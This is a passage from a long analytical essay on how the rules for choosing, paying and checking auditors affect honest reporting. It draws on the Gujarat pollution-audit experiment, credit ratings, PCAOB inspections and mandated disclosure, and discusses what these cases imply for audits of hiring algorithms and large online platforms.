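Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, puts different pollutants on one scale. If an auditor reported 140 units of dust, the recheck found 240 and the standard deviation was 100, the score would be −1. The researchers averaged the scores for six water pollutants and, separately, for three air pollutants, then averaged the two results. An overall score of zero meant the auditor had matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

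Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants that were still under the old rules. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with a second reading in both groups. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers sent teams to measure emissions at every plant they could reach, and the teams collected 2,953 samples from 408 plants.

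### More honest reports and less pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles. The rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit, where a plant would look compliant without looking remarkable:

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
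|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, the share of readings within the legal limit was 29 percentage points higher in the old-style audits than in the rechecks. Under the new rules, this gap shrank to about five points. Particle readings still clustered just below the limit, which shows that some false reporting continued.

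Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules. A fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of how much waste water will deplete a river's oxygen, at plants that discharge without further treatment. The legal limit is 30 milligrams per litre. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affected the average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the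 estimated fall was 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but most of them stayed above the limit, and plants slightly over it did little. The regulator's pattern of penalties probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only at plants that risked a severe penalty.

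The new rules did not increase the share of plants that submitted audits. About 70% of plants submitted them in each year of the experiment, and the difference between the two groups was never statistically significant. Plants that submitted nothing usually said that the requirement did not apply to them. Most New York employers gave the same reason when researchers asked about their missing bias audits.

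### Which of the changes worked?

The experiment compared the whole package with none of it, so it cannot establish how much each of the first three changes contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes one by one, and they doubted that some would work alone. A randomly assigned auditor paid the old price still could not afford to take the samples. Auditors could pocket higher pay if nobody checked their readings. Rechecks would do less good if a reputation for leniency still brought in customers.

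The evidence on paying auditors for accuracy is weaker because the bonus began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution had been falling at the plants under the new rules, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. Something else could have changed at the same time, though the timing makes the bonus the most likely cause. Rechecks may also have improved accuracy on their own. At plants under the old rules, auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked became more accurate, apparently because they realised it could happen again.

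The package cost an estimated $1,300 per plant, including the plants' own spending on pollution control. Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefits at $7,300, but that figure depends mostly on uncertain assumptions about the harm pollution does. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if auditors and recheckers began to collude.

### Changing who pays

Other industries have changed one part of the arrangement at a time. The two big American bond-rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issued the bonds, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched too, the difference disappeared.

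S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. The comparison with Moody's ratings rules out the explanation that all bonds had become safer. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where a favourable rating was worth most to the agency or the issuer.

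Higher ratings can still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors, so S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh. Investors who pay for ratings can also bias them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which the paying client's position biased participants' ratings, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduced the bias. If advocacy groups paid for audits of hiring software, their auditors might be biased in the opposite direction from auditors paid by employers. Gujarat's central fund avoided this problem because the money did not come from anyone who wanted a particular reading.

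Audits of overseas factories provide a much larger sample. Clothing, toy and electronics brands commission these audits to check suppliers for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and similar violations. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped by locked exits, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large audit company between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory with one another, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results.

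Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. The second result somewhat weakens the case for keeping an experienced auditor, although a company could keep the same audit firm and have it send different people. The team's gender mix and training mattered about as much. All-female teams recorded about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more. Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member added about 0.14 to the number of violations recorded, so four courses made nearly as much difference as who paid.

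These figures count recorded violations, and nobody checked how many violations there actually were. The brands, not the researchers, also decided who would pay, so an unmeasured difference could explain part of the gap. But 8% is small compared with the change in Gujarat. One plausible reason is that the brand nearly always chose which factories to audit and who would pay, so most factories probably had little chance to look for a lenient auditor even when they paid. If so, the power to choose the auditor may matter more than who pays.

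### Changing who chooses

Italy offers a cleaner test of whether it matters who chooses the auditor. Mayors appointed the auditors of their own towns' budgets until a 2011 reform introduced random assignment. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, each town switched only when its existing auditor's term ended, so some switched earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their finances. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses these differences in timing to compare the towns. After the switch, towns ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax, and the improvement lasted.

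The effect was largest where auditors had been most likely to be under the mayor's influence, which suggests that independence was responsible. It was also larger where the new auditors had more expertise. A randomly chosen auditor who doesn't understand the books may be independent but not very useful. The study measured towns' finances, so it doesn't directly show how many false reports the old auditors had signed. It also looked at mayors rather than companies, though mayors had the same power to pick a friendly auditor.

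After an accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding, South Korea adopted a rule that a company that has chosen its own financial auditor for six years must accept a government-appointed one for the next three (Asia Business Daily, *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery*). The government also appoints auditors for companies in financial or legal trouble. In total, 1,971 companies had government-appointed auditors in 2025, up from 1,667 in 2023 (Asia Business Daily, *1,971 Companies Had Designated Auditors Last Year*).

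The Korean results are harder to interpret. Companies due to get a government-appointed auditor in 2020 stopped inflating their profits through discretionary accruals (accounting estimates that leave room for judgement) in 2019. There was no evidence of better audits at companies whose auditor the government had appointed because they failed its financial criteria. Companies therefore argue that the prospect of a new auditor is what improves audits, whoever appoints it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. They have an interest in saying so, since they complain that appointed auditors take longer and cost more. But the argument is reasonable, because auditors have a reason to be more careful when they know another firm will see their files the following year.

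### Checking the auditor's work

American companies still choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has inspected those auditors and can punish them for poor work. Checking auditors' work is the part of the Gujarat package that lets the client keep choosing and paying the auditor.

Every auditor of a US-listed company is subject to these inspections, so there is no obvious comparison group inside the United States. But some foreign governments do not let American inspectors examine their auditors, even those that audit US-listed companies. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares these auditors with ones the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses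 in its internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. Their clients also manipulated their earnings less. Before the inspection programme began, the two groups of auditors did not observably differ.

The benefits of PCAOB inspections may extend to companies that are not listed in the United States. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied such companies in 55 countries, all with auditors registered with the PCAOB, and found that the first inspections improved their audits too.

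In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) studied inspections of audit firms in the United States. When inspectors found faults in a larger share of a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to give more clients an adverse opinion, the equivalent of a fail. In a 2015 draft of the study, which covered 13,933 audit reports, the predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% after a relatively clean inspection to 5.2% after a relatively critical one.

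The extra adverse opinions went disproportionately to companies that had misstated their accounts, which suggests that auditors were not just failing more clients indiscriminately to please the inspectors. Fees also rose, which suggests that auditors did more work. The inspectors asked whether each auditor had gathered enough evidence for its opinion, and they did not criticise any auditor in the sample for reaching the wrong one.

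Inspection left many problems undetected. Among clients of the four biggest audit firms whose accounts turned out to be wrong, only 9.0% had received an adverse opinion in 2013, up from 3.8% in 2010 but well below 19.9% in 2005. According to the published article, most earlier research had found little evidence that inspections improved audits inside the United States, and auditors told interviewers that many of the faults inspectors found were differences of professional judgement, which the inspectors deny.

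Surprise also seems to matter. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, a study of audit firms' inspections of their own staff, found that teams could often predict which audits would be inspected and worked harder on those. After a good rating, their effort returned to its earlier level. The colleges in Gujarat avoided this by choosing readings at random and arriving unannounced.

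### Would the same changes work for algorithms?

The Gujarat experiment was possible because chimney emissions could be measured again and compared with a fixed limit. A second team could take its own sample, using the same instrument in the same place, and expect a similar reading. It didn't need to ask the plant or the first auditor for data. The law had already set the limit at 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre.

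The impact ratios in New York's hiring audits come closest to a measurement that a second auditor can repeat. Two auditors with the same records of who applied and who advanced should get the same ratios. The city could choose a fifth of the posted audits at random, obtain the original records and have a second auditor repeat the calculation. This would expose an auditor who had picked a flattering subset of applicants, invented scores or compared the wrong groups. It would cost little, since the work is mostly arithmetic. But the second auditor would still depend on the employer or software vendor for the records, and could not determine the race of applicants who had never stated it. To collect new data, much as a pollution auditor does by taking another sample from a chimney, the second auditor would have to run test applications through the software.

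A second auditor could also recheck whether European platforms meet some of their duties, such as Facebook's 72-hour limit for deciding complaints. If the first auditor reports four late decisions in a sample of 200 and the second finds 24 in another 200, chance is not a believable explanation for the difference, though it would be if the second found seven. But Facebook chose the 72-hour limit itself, while Gujarat's plants could not set their own pollution limits. A randomly assigned auditor might accurately confirm that a platform had met an undemanding target.

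The broadest duties have no comparable measurement to check an audit against. Two careful auditors can disagree about whether a platform's protections for children are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which may explain why X received a milder verdict after it changed auditors. A second opinion cannot show which auditor was lenient. Bonuses for accuracy could even do harm. Auditors in Gujarat earned them by matching a measurement, but an auditor of systemic risks would earn them by predicting the second auditor's opinion, and the safest prediction is usually the conventional view.

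Regulators could turn parts of these duties into measurements. For example, a tester could open 100 accounts registered to 13-year-olds, watch the first 50 videos recommended to each, and count those that promote self-harm. Someone would first have to decide which videos counted and how many were too many. Another tester could repeat the test the following week, but the platform might have updated its software by then. Pollution also varies from week to week, but the Gujarat researchers could average nine pollutants over many plants. When an auditor has only two or three platforms as clients, there are far fewer results to show whether its errors come from chance or poor work.

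The American inspections suit these vaguer duties better, because an inspector can find that an auditor had too little evidence without knowing the right answer. An inspector could ask EY for the test behind its statement that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", and record a fault if there was no test. The inspector could also ask Deloitte whether its sample of a single video for LinkedIn was enough. Neither the New York law nor the Digital Services Act creates a body to carry out such inspections. Any new body would also need standards for how much evidence is enough. Accountants have such standards but still disagree about them.

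Random assignment would be easier to introduce in New York, where the work is simple and several firms already do it, than in Europe. Three accounting networks dominate the European platform audits, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Choosing among the three networks at random would not change their shared policy on duties under investigation. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. The Italian results are a reason to limit random assignment to firms with the right expertise.

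Even where the methods used in Gujarat can be applied to algorithmic audits, they may not produce as large an improvement. Many auditors in Gujarat were apparently making up readings, which left much room for improvement. There is no evidence of fabrication on that scale among the firms that audit large platforms. Their weaknesses are mostly narrow tests, borrowed criteria and missing conclusions, and random assignment would not fix these unless the rules also changed what auditors must do.

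The plants' response also depended on the regulator, since the plants that cleaned up were those whose electricity it was most likely to cut off. New York's audit law lets an employer keep using its software even if an honest audit finds an impact ratio of 0.4, so more truthful audits there would influence hiring mainly through fear of a discrimination lawsuit or bad publicity.

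## Which findings reach the public?

An honest audit can lead to bad publicity or a lawsuit only if somebody outside the company sees it. In New York City, an employer might never commission the audit, keep the result private, post only a summary, or take the summary down later. A large platform in the EU has fewer ways to withhold findings because regulators receive the full report, but the platform can black out parts of the public version.

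### Audits that employers kept to themselves

In interviews for *Null Compliance*, multiple New York auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the completed audit.

These interviews are decent evidence that employers have withheld audits, but they don't show how often. An auditor knows whether it delivered a report and can look for it on the client's website, although it might miss one posted in an obscure place. However, the accounts are anonymous and second-hand, "multiple" could mean as few as two, and nobody counted the withheld audits. Groves and colleagues' own article mentions unposted audits only as a possibility, and neither study quotes an employer admitting that it withheld one.

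The motive is less certain. Wright and colleagues suggest that some employers may be withholding audits on their lawyers' advice, for fear of a discrimination case. A posted audit discloses figures that federal regulators would normally have to pursue a complaint to obtain. When the researchers published their study in 2024, they knew of no complaints to the city under the audit law, so the risk of a fine must have looked small. This is their conjecture, and no lawyer or employer in either study describes such advice. Practitioners disagreed about how much a posted audit would help an applicant. One told Groves and colleagues that it could support a lawsuit, while another thought that an applicant complaining to the city would face an impossible burden of proof.

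Auditors also said in the interviews that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Because the ratios that employers had posted were mostly high, Wright and colleagues thought employers might be withholding low ones. But Gerchick and colleagues found a low ratio in 53% of posted audits, which roughly matches the auditors' impression, so the contrast is weak evidence of withholding.

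### Summaries, replacements and removals

Employers have to post only a summary, so anything else the auditor wrote can stay private. Even the summary may lack the main results. Holistic AI's audit of the property company Lendlease, for example, gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity. Wright and colleagues do not explain the omission.

Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors often replaced old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. This is lawful because the city requires employers to post only their most recent audit. But if the ratio for Black women was 0.70 last year and is 0.90 this year, a visitor to the website sees only the 0.90 and wouldn't know to ask what changed or whether the employer rejected people unfairly in the meantime. An employer could also correct or improve a report without anyone noticing. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers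 keep every old report online and put the year in the web address of each new one.

Some reports have disappeared without a replacement. Wright and colleagues learned of one employer that had removed its audit before their search began in late October 2023. Other researchers had saved a copy, which shows impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer did not reply to questions, and Wright and colleagues note that it may have stopped using the tool in New York. But the city's final rule requires a summary to stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool, and the city had been enforcing the law for less than four months when the search began. If the law covered the tool and the employer used it at any time in those months, the summary should still have been online.

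A different report disappeared from its website after Gerchick and colleagues had extracted its figures but before they had checked them. They had not saved a proper copy, so they dropped the report from their data. Some of the 19 reports that Groves and colleagues found early on have also disappeared.

This doesn't prove that employers remove reports because the results are bad. Low ratios are common among the reports that stayed online, and a report may have disappeared when a company redesigned its website. As far as Gerchick and colleagues know, New York has no public register of audits. Outsiders can therefore discover a removal only if somebody saved a copy, and they can't discover an audit that the employer never posted.

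One person Groves and colleagues interviewed suggested requiring software vendors to publish the audits of every employer that uses their tools. A vendor with 50 clients but only 12 audits would then face questions about the gap. However, many vendors are based outside the city, which has no authority over them.

### How selective posting distorts the record

Selective publication means posting favourable audits or results while withholding, removing or redacting others. It can badly mislead readers even if every posted audit is accurate. Suppose half of 100 completed audits are adverse, meaning they contain a result the employer would rather not publish. If employers post 80% of the clean audits but only 20% of the adverse ones, the public will see 40 clean audits and 10 adverse ones. Only 20% of the posted audits will be adverse, compared with 50% of all completed audits.

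| | Completed | Share posted | Posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audits | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Adverse audits | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50% | 50 |

A researcher who found every posted audit would conclude that 20% of audits were adverse (10 out of 50), but the true figure across all 100 audits is 50%. Reading the posted audits more carefully would not correct this estimate, because the missing information is in the 50 audits that were not posted.

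In New York, 53% of the posted audits contain a low ratio, so employers are clearly not suppressing every unwelcome result. But this does not show that suppression is rare. If employers had posted audits at the rates in the example, 82% of all completed audits would need to contain a low ratio to produce that 53%. (Out of 100 audits, employers would post about 16 of the 82 with a low ratio and 14 of the other 18.) If employers had posted 80% of the audits without a low ratio and 60% of those with one, about 60% of all completed audits would contain a low ratio. With no selection at all, the share would be 53%. The posted audits fit all three possibilities equally well.

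Employers may also care about some low ratios much more than others. A company might post a ratio of 0.75 for a group of 30 applicants, which could easily be due to chance, but withhold the same ratio for a group of 3,000. Counting the audits with any low ratio would not reveal this difference.

The number of audits that auditors have completed is unknown. Few firms do this work, so the city could ask each one for a list of its clients and compare it with what those clients have posted. The auditors might refuse, and Wright and colleagues say the law gives the city's enforcement department no power to demand such records.

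### What can readers infer from silence?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, buyers treat a seller's silence as a bad sign, which forces nearly every seller to disclose even bad news without a law requiring it.

In a hiring-software version of the argument, five employers have impact ratios of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Applicants know that all five have been audited and prefer employers with higher ratios.

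1. If nobody publishes, applicants assume that each employer has the average ratio, 0.7. The employers with 0.9 and 0.8 are better than that, so they publish.

2. Applicants now know that the silent employers have 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5, an average of 0.6. The employer with 0.7 publishes to avoid being taken for a worse one.

3. The average among the silent employers falls to 0.55, so the employer with 0.6 publishes.

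4. Only the employer with 0.5 is still silent, and applicants can work out its ratio anyway.

The argument holds only if readers know that the company has a result, the company cannot lie about it, and publishing it costs little. Readers must also be suspicious enough when the company publishes nothing, and the company must care what they think.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people are suspicious of silence. In each round, one participant saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second participant then guessed the number. The first earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. If the theory were right, the first participant would reveal every number except perhaps 1, and the second would take silence to mean 1.

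Participants revealed high numbers but often kept low ones to themselves. Withholding helped them, because guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. Guessers became more sceptical when the researchers told them the true number after every round. Job applicants rarely get such feedback, because nobody tells them after a rejection what an unposted audit contained. The experiment was a simple game, though, and an employment lawyer or investigative journalist may be much harder to fool than an ordinary participant.

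In New York, even a perfectly sceptical reader would struggle with null compliance, because the reader does not know whether a silent employer has an audit to hide. Suppose the 100 audits from the earlier example belong to 100 different employers in a city with 1,000 employers. The other 900 have no audit, mostly because they do not use a tool that the law covers. Fifty of the audited employers have posted nothing, and 40 of those have adverse results.

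- If readers know which 100 employers have audits, silence is damning, because 40 of the 50 silent ones (80%) are hiding an adverse result.

- If readers don't know, there are 950 silent employers, and only 40 of them (about 4%) are hiding one.

In the second case, it would be unfair to think badly of an employer for posting nothing, so an employer with something to hide can safely stay silent. An employer with a good result also gains less from posting it. Wright and colleagues point out that publishing even a ratio above 0.8 could conceivably help someone who sues the employer.

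Europe's official list of platforms mostly solves this problem for whole reports, because anyone can check which services must have an audit. The argument about silence then applies to the passages that a platform has blacked out, but it is weaker there because the law accepts some good reasons for hiding them.

### What platforms may black out

Article 42 of the Digital Services Act lets a platform remove information from its public audit and risk reports if publishing it might disclose confidential information about the company or its users, create significant security weaknesses in the service, undermine public security, or harm users. The platform must give regulators the complete reports and explain each removal to them, but it does not have to explain the removals to the public.

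The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. Under its *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, information is confidential only if few people know it, disclosure would likely cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in knowing. A platform can't claim that a whole risk assessment is confidential, and the Commission may treat unjustified redactions as a breach of the Act. Where secrecy is absolutely necessary, the platform can paraphrase a passage instead of deleting it.

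For example, a platform could reasonably hide the number of messages per hour that triggers its spam filter, because spammers would stay just below it. It would have a much weaker case for hiding an auditor's finding that nobody had tested the filter in Polish.

Platforms have used the exceptions to different degrees. After the first reports came out, the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* singled out TikTok and X for blacking out blocks of text in their risk assessments. The first 19 services had to assess their risks in 2023, but according to the Commission's guidance, they had to publish only the assessments from 2024 onwards. The Commission encouraged them to publish the earlier ones as well.

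### A journalist's request for X's risk assessment

X's 2023 assessment led to a long dispute about who decides what the public may see. The company sent it to the Commission on 14 September 2023, and a journalist requested a copy 12 days later under the EU's freedom of information law. The Commission refused in November, citing X's commercial interests. In December it opened an investigation of X, partly because it thought the assessment had not dealt properly with certain risks. When the journalist appealed, the Commission gave that investigation as a further reason to refuse.

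The Commission relied on a general presumption to refuse access to the report without assessing its contents. EU courts allow this legal shortcut for some kinds of file, such as those on company mergers. The journalist took the case to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, and the Ombudsman's staff inspected the report.

The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) rejected the comparison with mergers. Merger rules are designed to protect companies' secrets, but the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their risk assessments, even during an investigation, so those assessments cannot be entirely confidential.

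X had already posted a redacted version of the report on 27 November 2024, the last day allowed. The journalist complained that key parts were missing. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to examine the report, including the blacked-out passages, and either release them or explain specifically why it could not.

The Commission declined. It also argued that wanting to scrutinise a platform's compliance was a private interest, like a person's interest in defending a court case. The European Ombudsman disagreed on both points in *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) and closed the case in May with a finding of maladministration, meaning an EU institution failed to act properly. MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) notes that such findings are not legally binding, so the Ombudsman could not make the Commission release anything.

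The case also casts doubt on how well the European Commission checks redactions. In March 2025 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it examines each public version to make sure the platform has not removed too much. It later said it had not contested X's redactions. Perhaps it had checked them and found them all justified, but it never shared an assessment that anyone could review. It also maintained that it could not judge whether the report contained commercially sensitive information, which is hard to reconcile with checking whether X had removed too much.

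The dispute concerned a risk assessment, but the same article of the Act governs redactions in audit reports. The Commission has since adopted internal rules that let it presume secrecy for any document in a procedure under the Act. Two legal challenges to those rules were pending in November 2025.

### When is secrecy justified?

Security is the best reason for redacting an audit. People who spread spam or images of child abuse could use a detailed account of a platform's defences to evade them. Trade secrets can also deserve protection, for instance when an auditor describes how a company weighs the signals in its recommender system. Both arguments apply to technical details but seldom to the auditor's conclusion. They are weak reasons to redact New York's impact ratios, which reveal almost nothing about how the software works.

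The argument about candour is more difficult. The Commission told the Ombudsman that releasing risk assessments early could discourage platforms from including certain information, and that public reactions could interfere with auditors' work. The Ombudsman replied that platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and face fines if they don't. Some platforms had published their assessments before their auditors finished, apparently without seeing a problem. The Commission itself had announced preliminary findings against X in July 2024, a month before X's auditor completed its report.

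Fines don't guarantee that platforms will be candid with their auditors, though. X withheld material that it considered privileged from its first auditor, FTI. It could have redacted any mention of that material from the public version of the report, but it knew that the Commission, which was investigating it, would receive the complete version. Allowing platforms to hide more from the public would not remove their reason to be guarded with auditors, because the regulator would still see the full report.

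Publication itself is riskier for New York's employers, because a rejected applicant can use a posted audit in court. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, a promise that employers won't face liability for what they disclose under a local audit law. Such a promise would probably lead employers to post more audits, but it would also weaken one of the few ways a bad audit result can have consequences for them.

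The city could avoid that trade-off by requiring auditors to send it every completed audit and then publishing a list of the audited employers. The employers would still have to post their own summaries, but anyone could see which summaries were missing. The city could also publish the share of all completed audits that contained low ratios, without naming the employers.

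## When has compulsory disclosure changed what companies do?

Even if every employer in New York City posted its full audit, hiring would change only if somebody read the audits and gave employers a reason to act on them. Governments have long required companies to publish information on subjects from bank loans to restaurant hygiene, and scholars disagree about how often this changes what companies do. The best-measured cases suggest that it can, mainly when people who can cost the company money see the information without having to look for it.

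### Two views of disclosure

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, describe disclosure as a chain of events. A law makes a company publish a fact. People take the fact into account when they decide what to buy, where to work or how to invest. The company notices the change and improves its product or conduct. People use a new fact if they care about it, understand it, and receive it in a form and at a time that fit how they already make decisions. The company responds only if it can tell what people are reacting to and has something to lose.

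A disclosure law can change behaviour without achieving what lawmakers wanted. Nutrition labels, for example, might lead shoppers to choose biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat. Fung and colleagues took this distinction into account when they reviewed the research on eight American disclosure policies. They rated three highly effective (company accounts, restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles, and mortgage lending by race), three moderately effective (nutrition labels, toxic pollution, and hazardous chemicals at work) and two ineffective (death rates from heart surgery, and advance notice of plant closures).

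In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of his book with Carl Schneider, Ben-Shahar (2014) argues that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." Disclosures describe complicated facts in complicated language, so most people don't read or understand them. Simplifying them doesn't solve the problem, because each one competes with all the others for people's attention. The US consumer finance regulator designed a much better mortgage form that did well in its tests, but borrowers completing a real mortgage receive at least 50 forms, often totaling more than 100 pages. Ben-Shahar also thinks expert advisers mostly substitute for mandated disclosure and don't need it to do their work.

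The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. But the two sides disagree less than this suggests. Fung and colleagues rated only three of their eight policies highly effective, and specialists do most of the reading in two of those three. The Los Angeles restaurant grades were their only clear success with ordinary readers, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated the grades as a success.

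### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for many years without making them show customers the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens, and a month later the county voted to introduce grade cards. From January 1998, inspectors gave restaurants an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, and a C for 70 to 79. Those that scored below 70 got a card showing only the score. Restaurants had to display the card wherever their city had adopted the rule.

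Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied inspection scores and sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They found that requiring restaurants to display hygiene grade cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after allowing for changes in how inspectors calculated them. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth almost $15,000 a year. Where display was voluntary, scores rose by 3.25 points, although those restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory.

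Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Once the cards were in windows, an inspector who gave a restaurant 89 instead of 90 could cost its owner about $13,000 a year. Jin and Leslie therefore checked hospital records and found that admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, so hygiene had presumably improved. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the 20% figure in 61% of the debates they examined over similar schemes elsewhere.

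Ho and colleagues also re-examined the hospital result, and it did not hold up. They extended the data from five years to 26 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to health departments. These records showed that a huge salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by eggs from a single ranch, had hit Southern California in the years before the cards. Cases were already falling across the region when Los Angeles introduced the cards. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When the researchers repeated the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced the cards, they found about the same apparent effect there.

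In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their comparison with California as a whole. They conceded that the decline was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles cards might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but it can't explain why cases began to fall several years before the cards existed. The evidence that the cards prevented illness is now weak.

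Ho and colleagues did not re-test the findings on scores and revenue. Those findings are good evidence that customers reacted to the grades and that restaurants then scored better, but without the hospital result it is much less certain that kitchens became cleaner. There is some reason to suspect that inspectors were lenient. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and, according to the Transparency Policy Project, found grade inflation in San Diego and serious inconsistency among inspectors in New York. A grade that customers care about puts pressure on the person who awards it. Restaurants could neither hire nor replace these inspectors, who were public officials, so the pressure would probably be greater on an auditor paid by the company being audited.

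### Mine safety in financial reports

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a clause to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. The clause required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to list their safety violations in quarterly and annual reports. They also had to notify investors within four business days if an inspector issued an "imminent danger order", which is more serious than an ordinary citation.

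All this information was already on the mine safety agency's website, usually within a day of the inspection. Researchers can therefore use the law to test whether it matters where information appears. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 companies under the new rule with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. At the companies' mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. The fall in injuries is important because the new reports dealt mostly with citations, so a company that only wanted its reports to look better would have had less reason to prevent injuries.

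Public anger about the disaster might have affected the registered companies more than the others. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 mine safety law that followed similar disasters but applied to every mine. They found that the two groups had reacted to it in the same way. The improvement came with a fall of about 0.9% in labour productivity.

The pressure seems to have come from investors. A company's share price fell by 0.41% on average after it filed notice of an imminent danger order. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment. Both reactions were stronger than when the order appeared only on the agency's website. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* quotes the researchers calling SEC filings "the billboards of the financial community".

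This case partly supports Ben-Shahar, because there was still a lot of room for improvement after ten years of safety data on a public website. But it counts against his view that specialists don't need mandated disclosure. Fund managers could have looked up the same violations at any time, yet they reacted more strongly once the law put those violations in documents they already read.

### The Danish pay gap and other side effects

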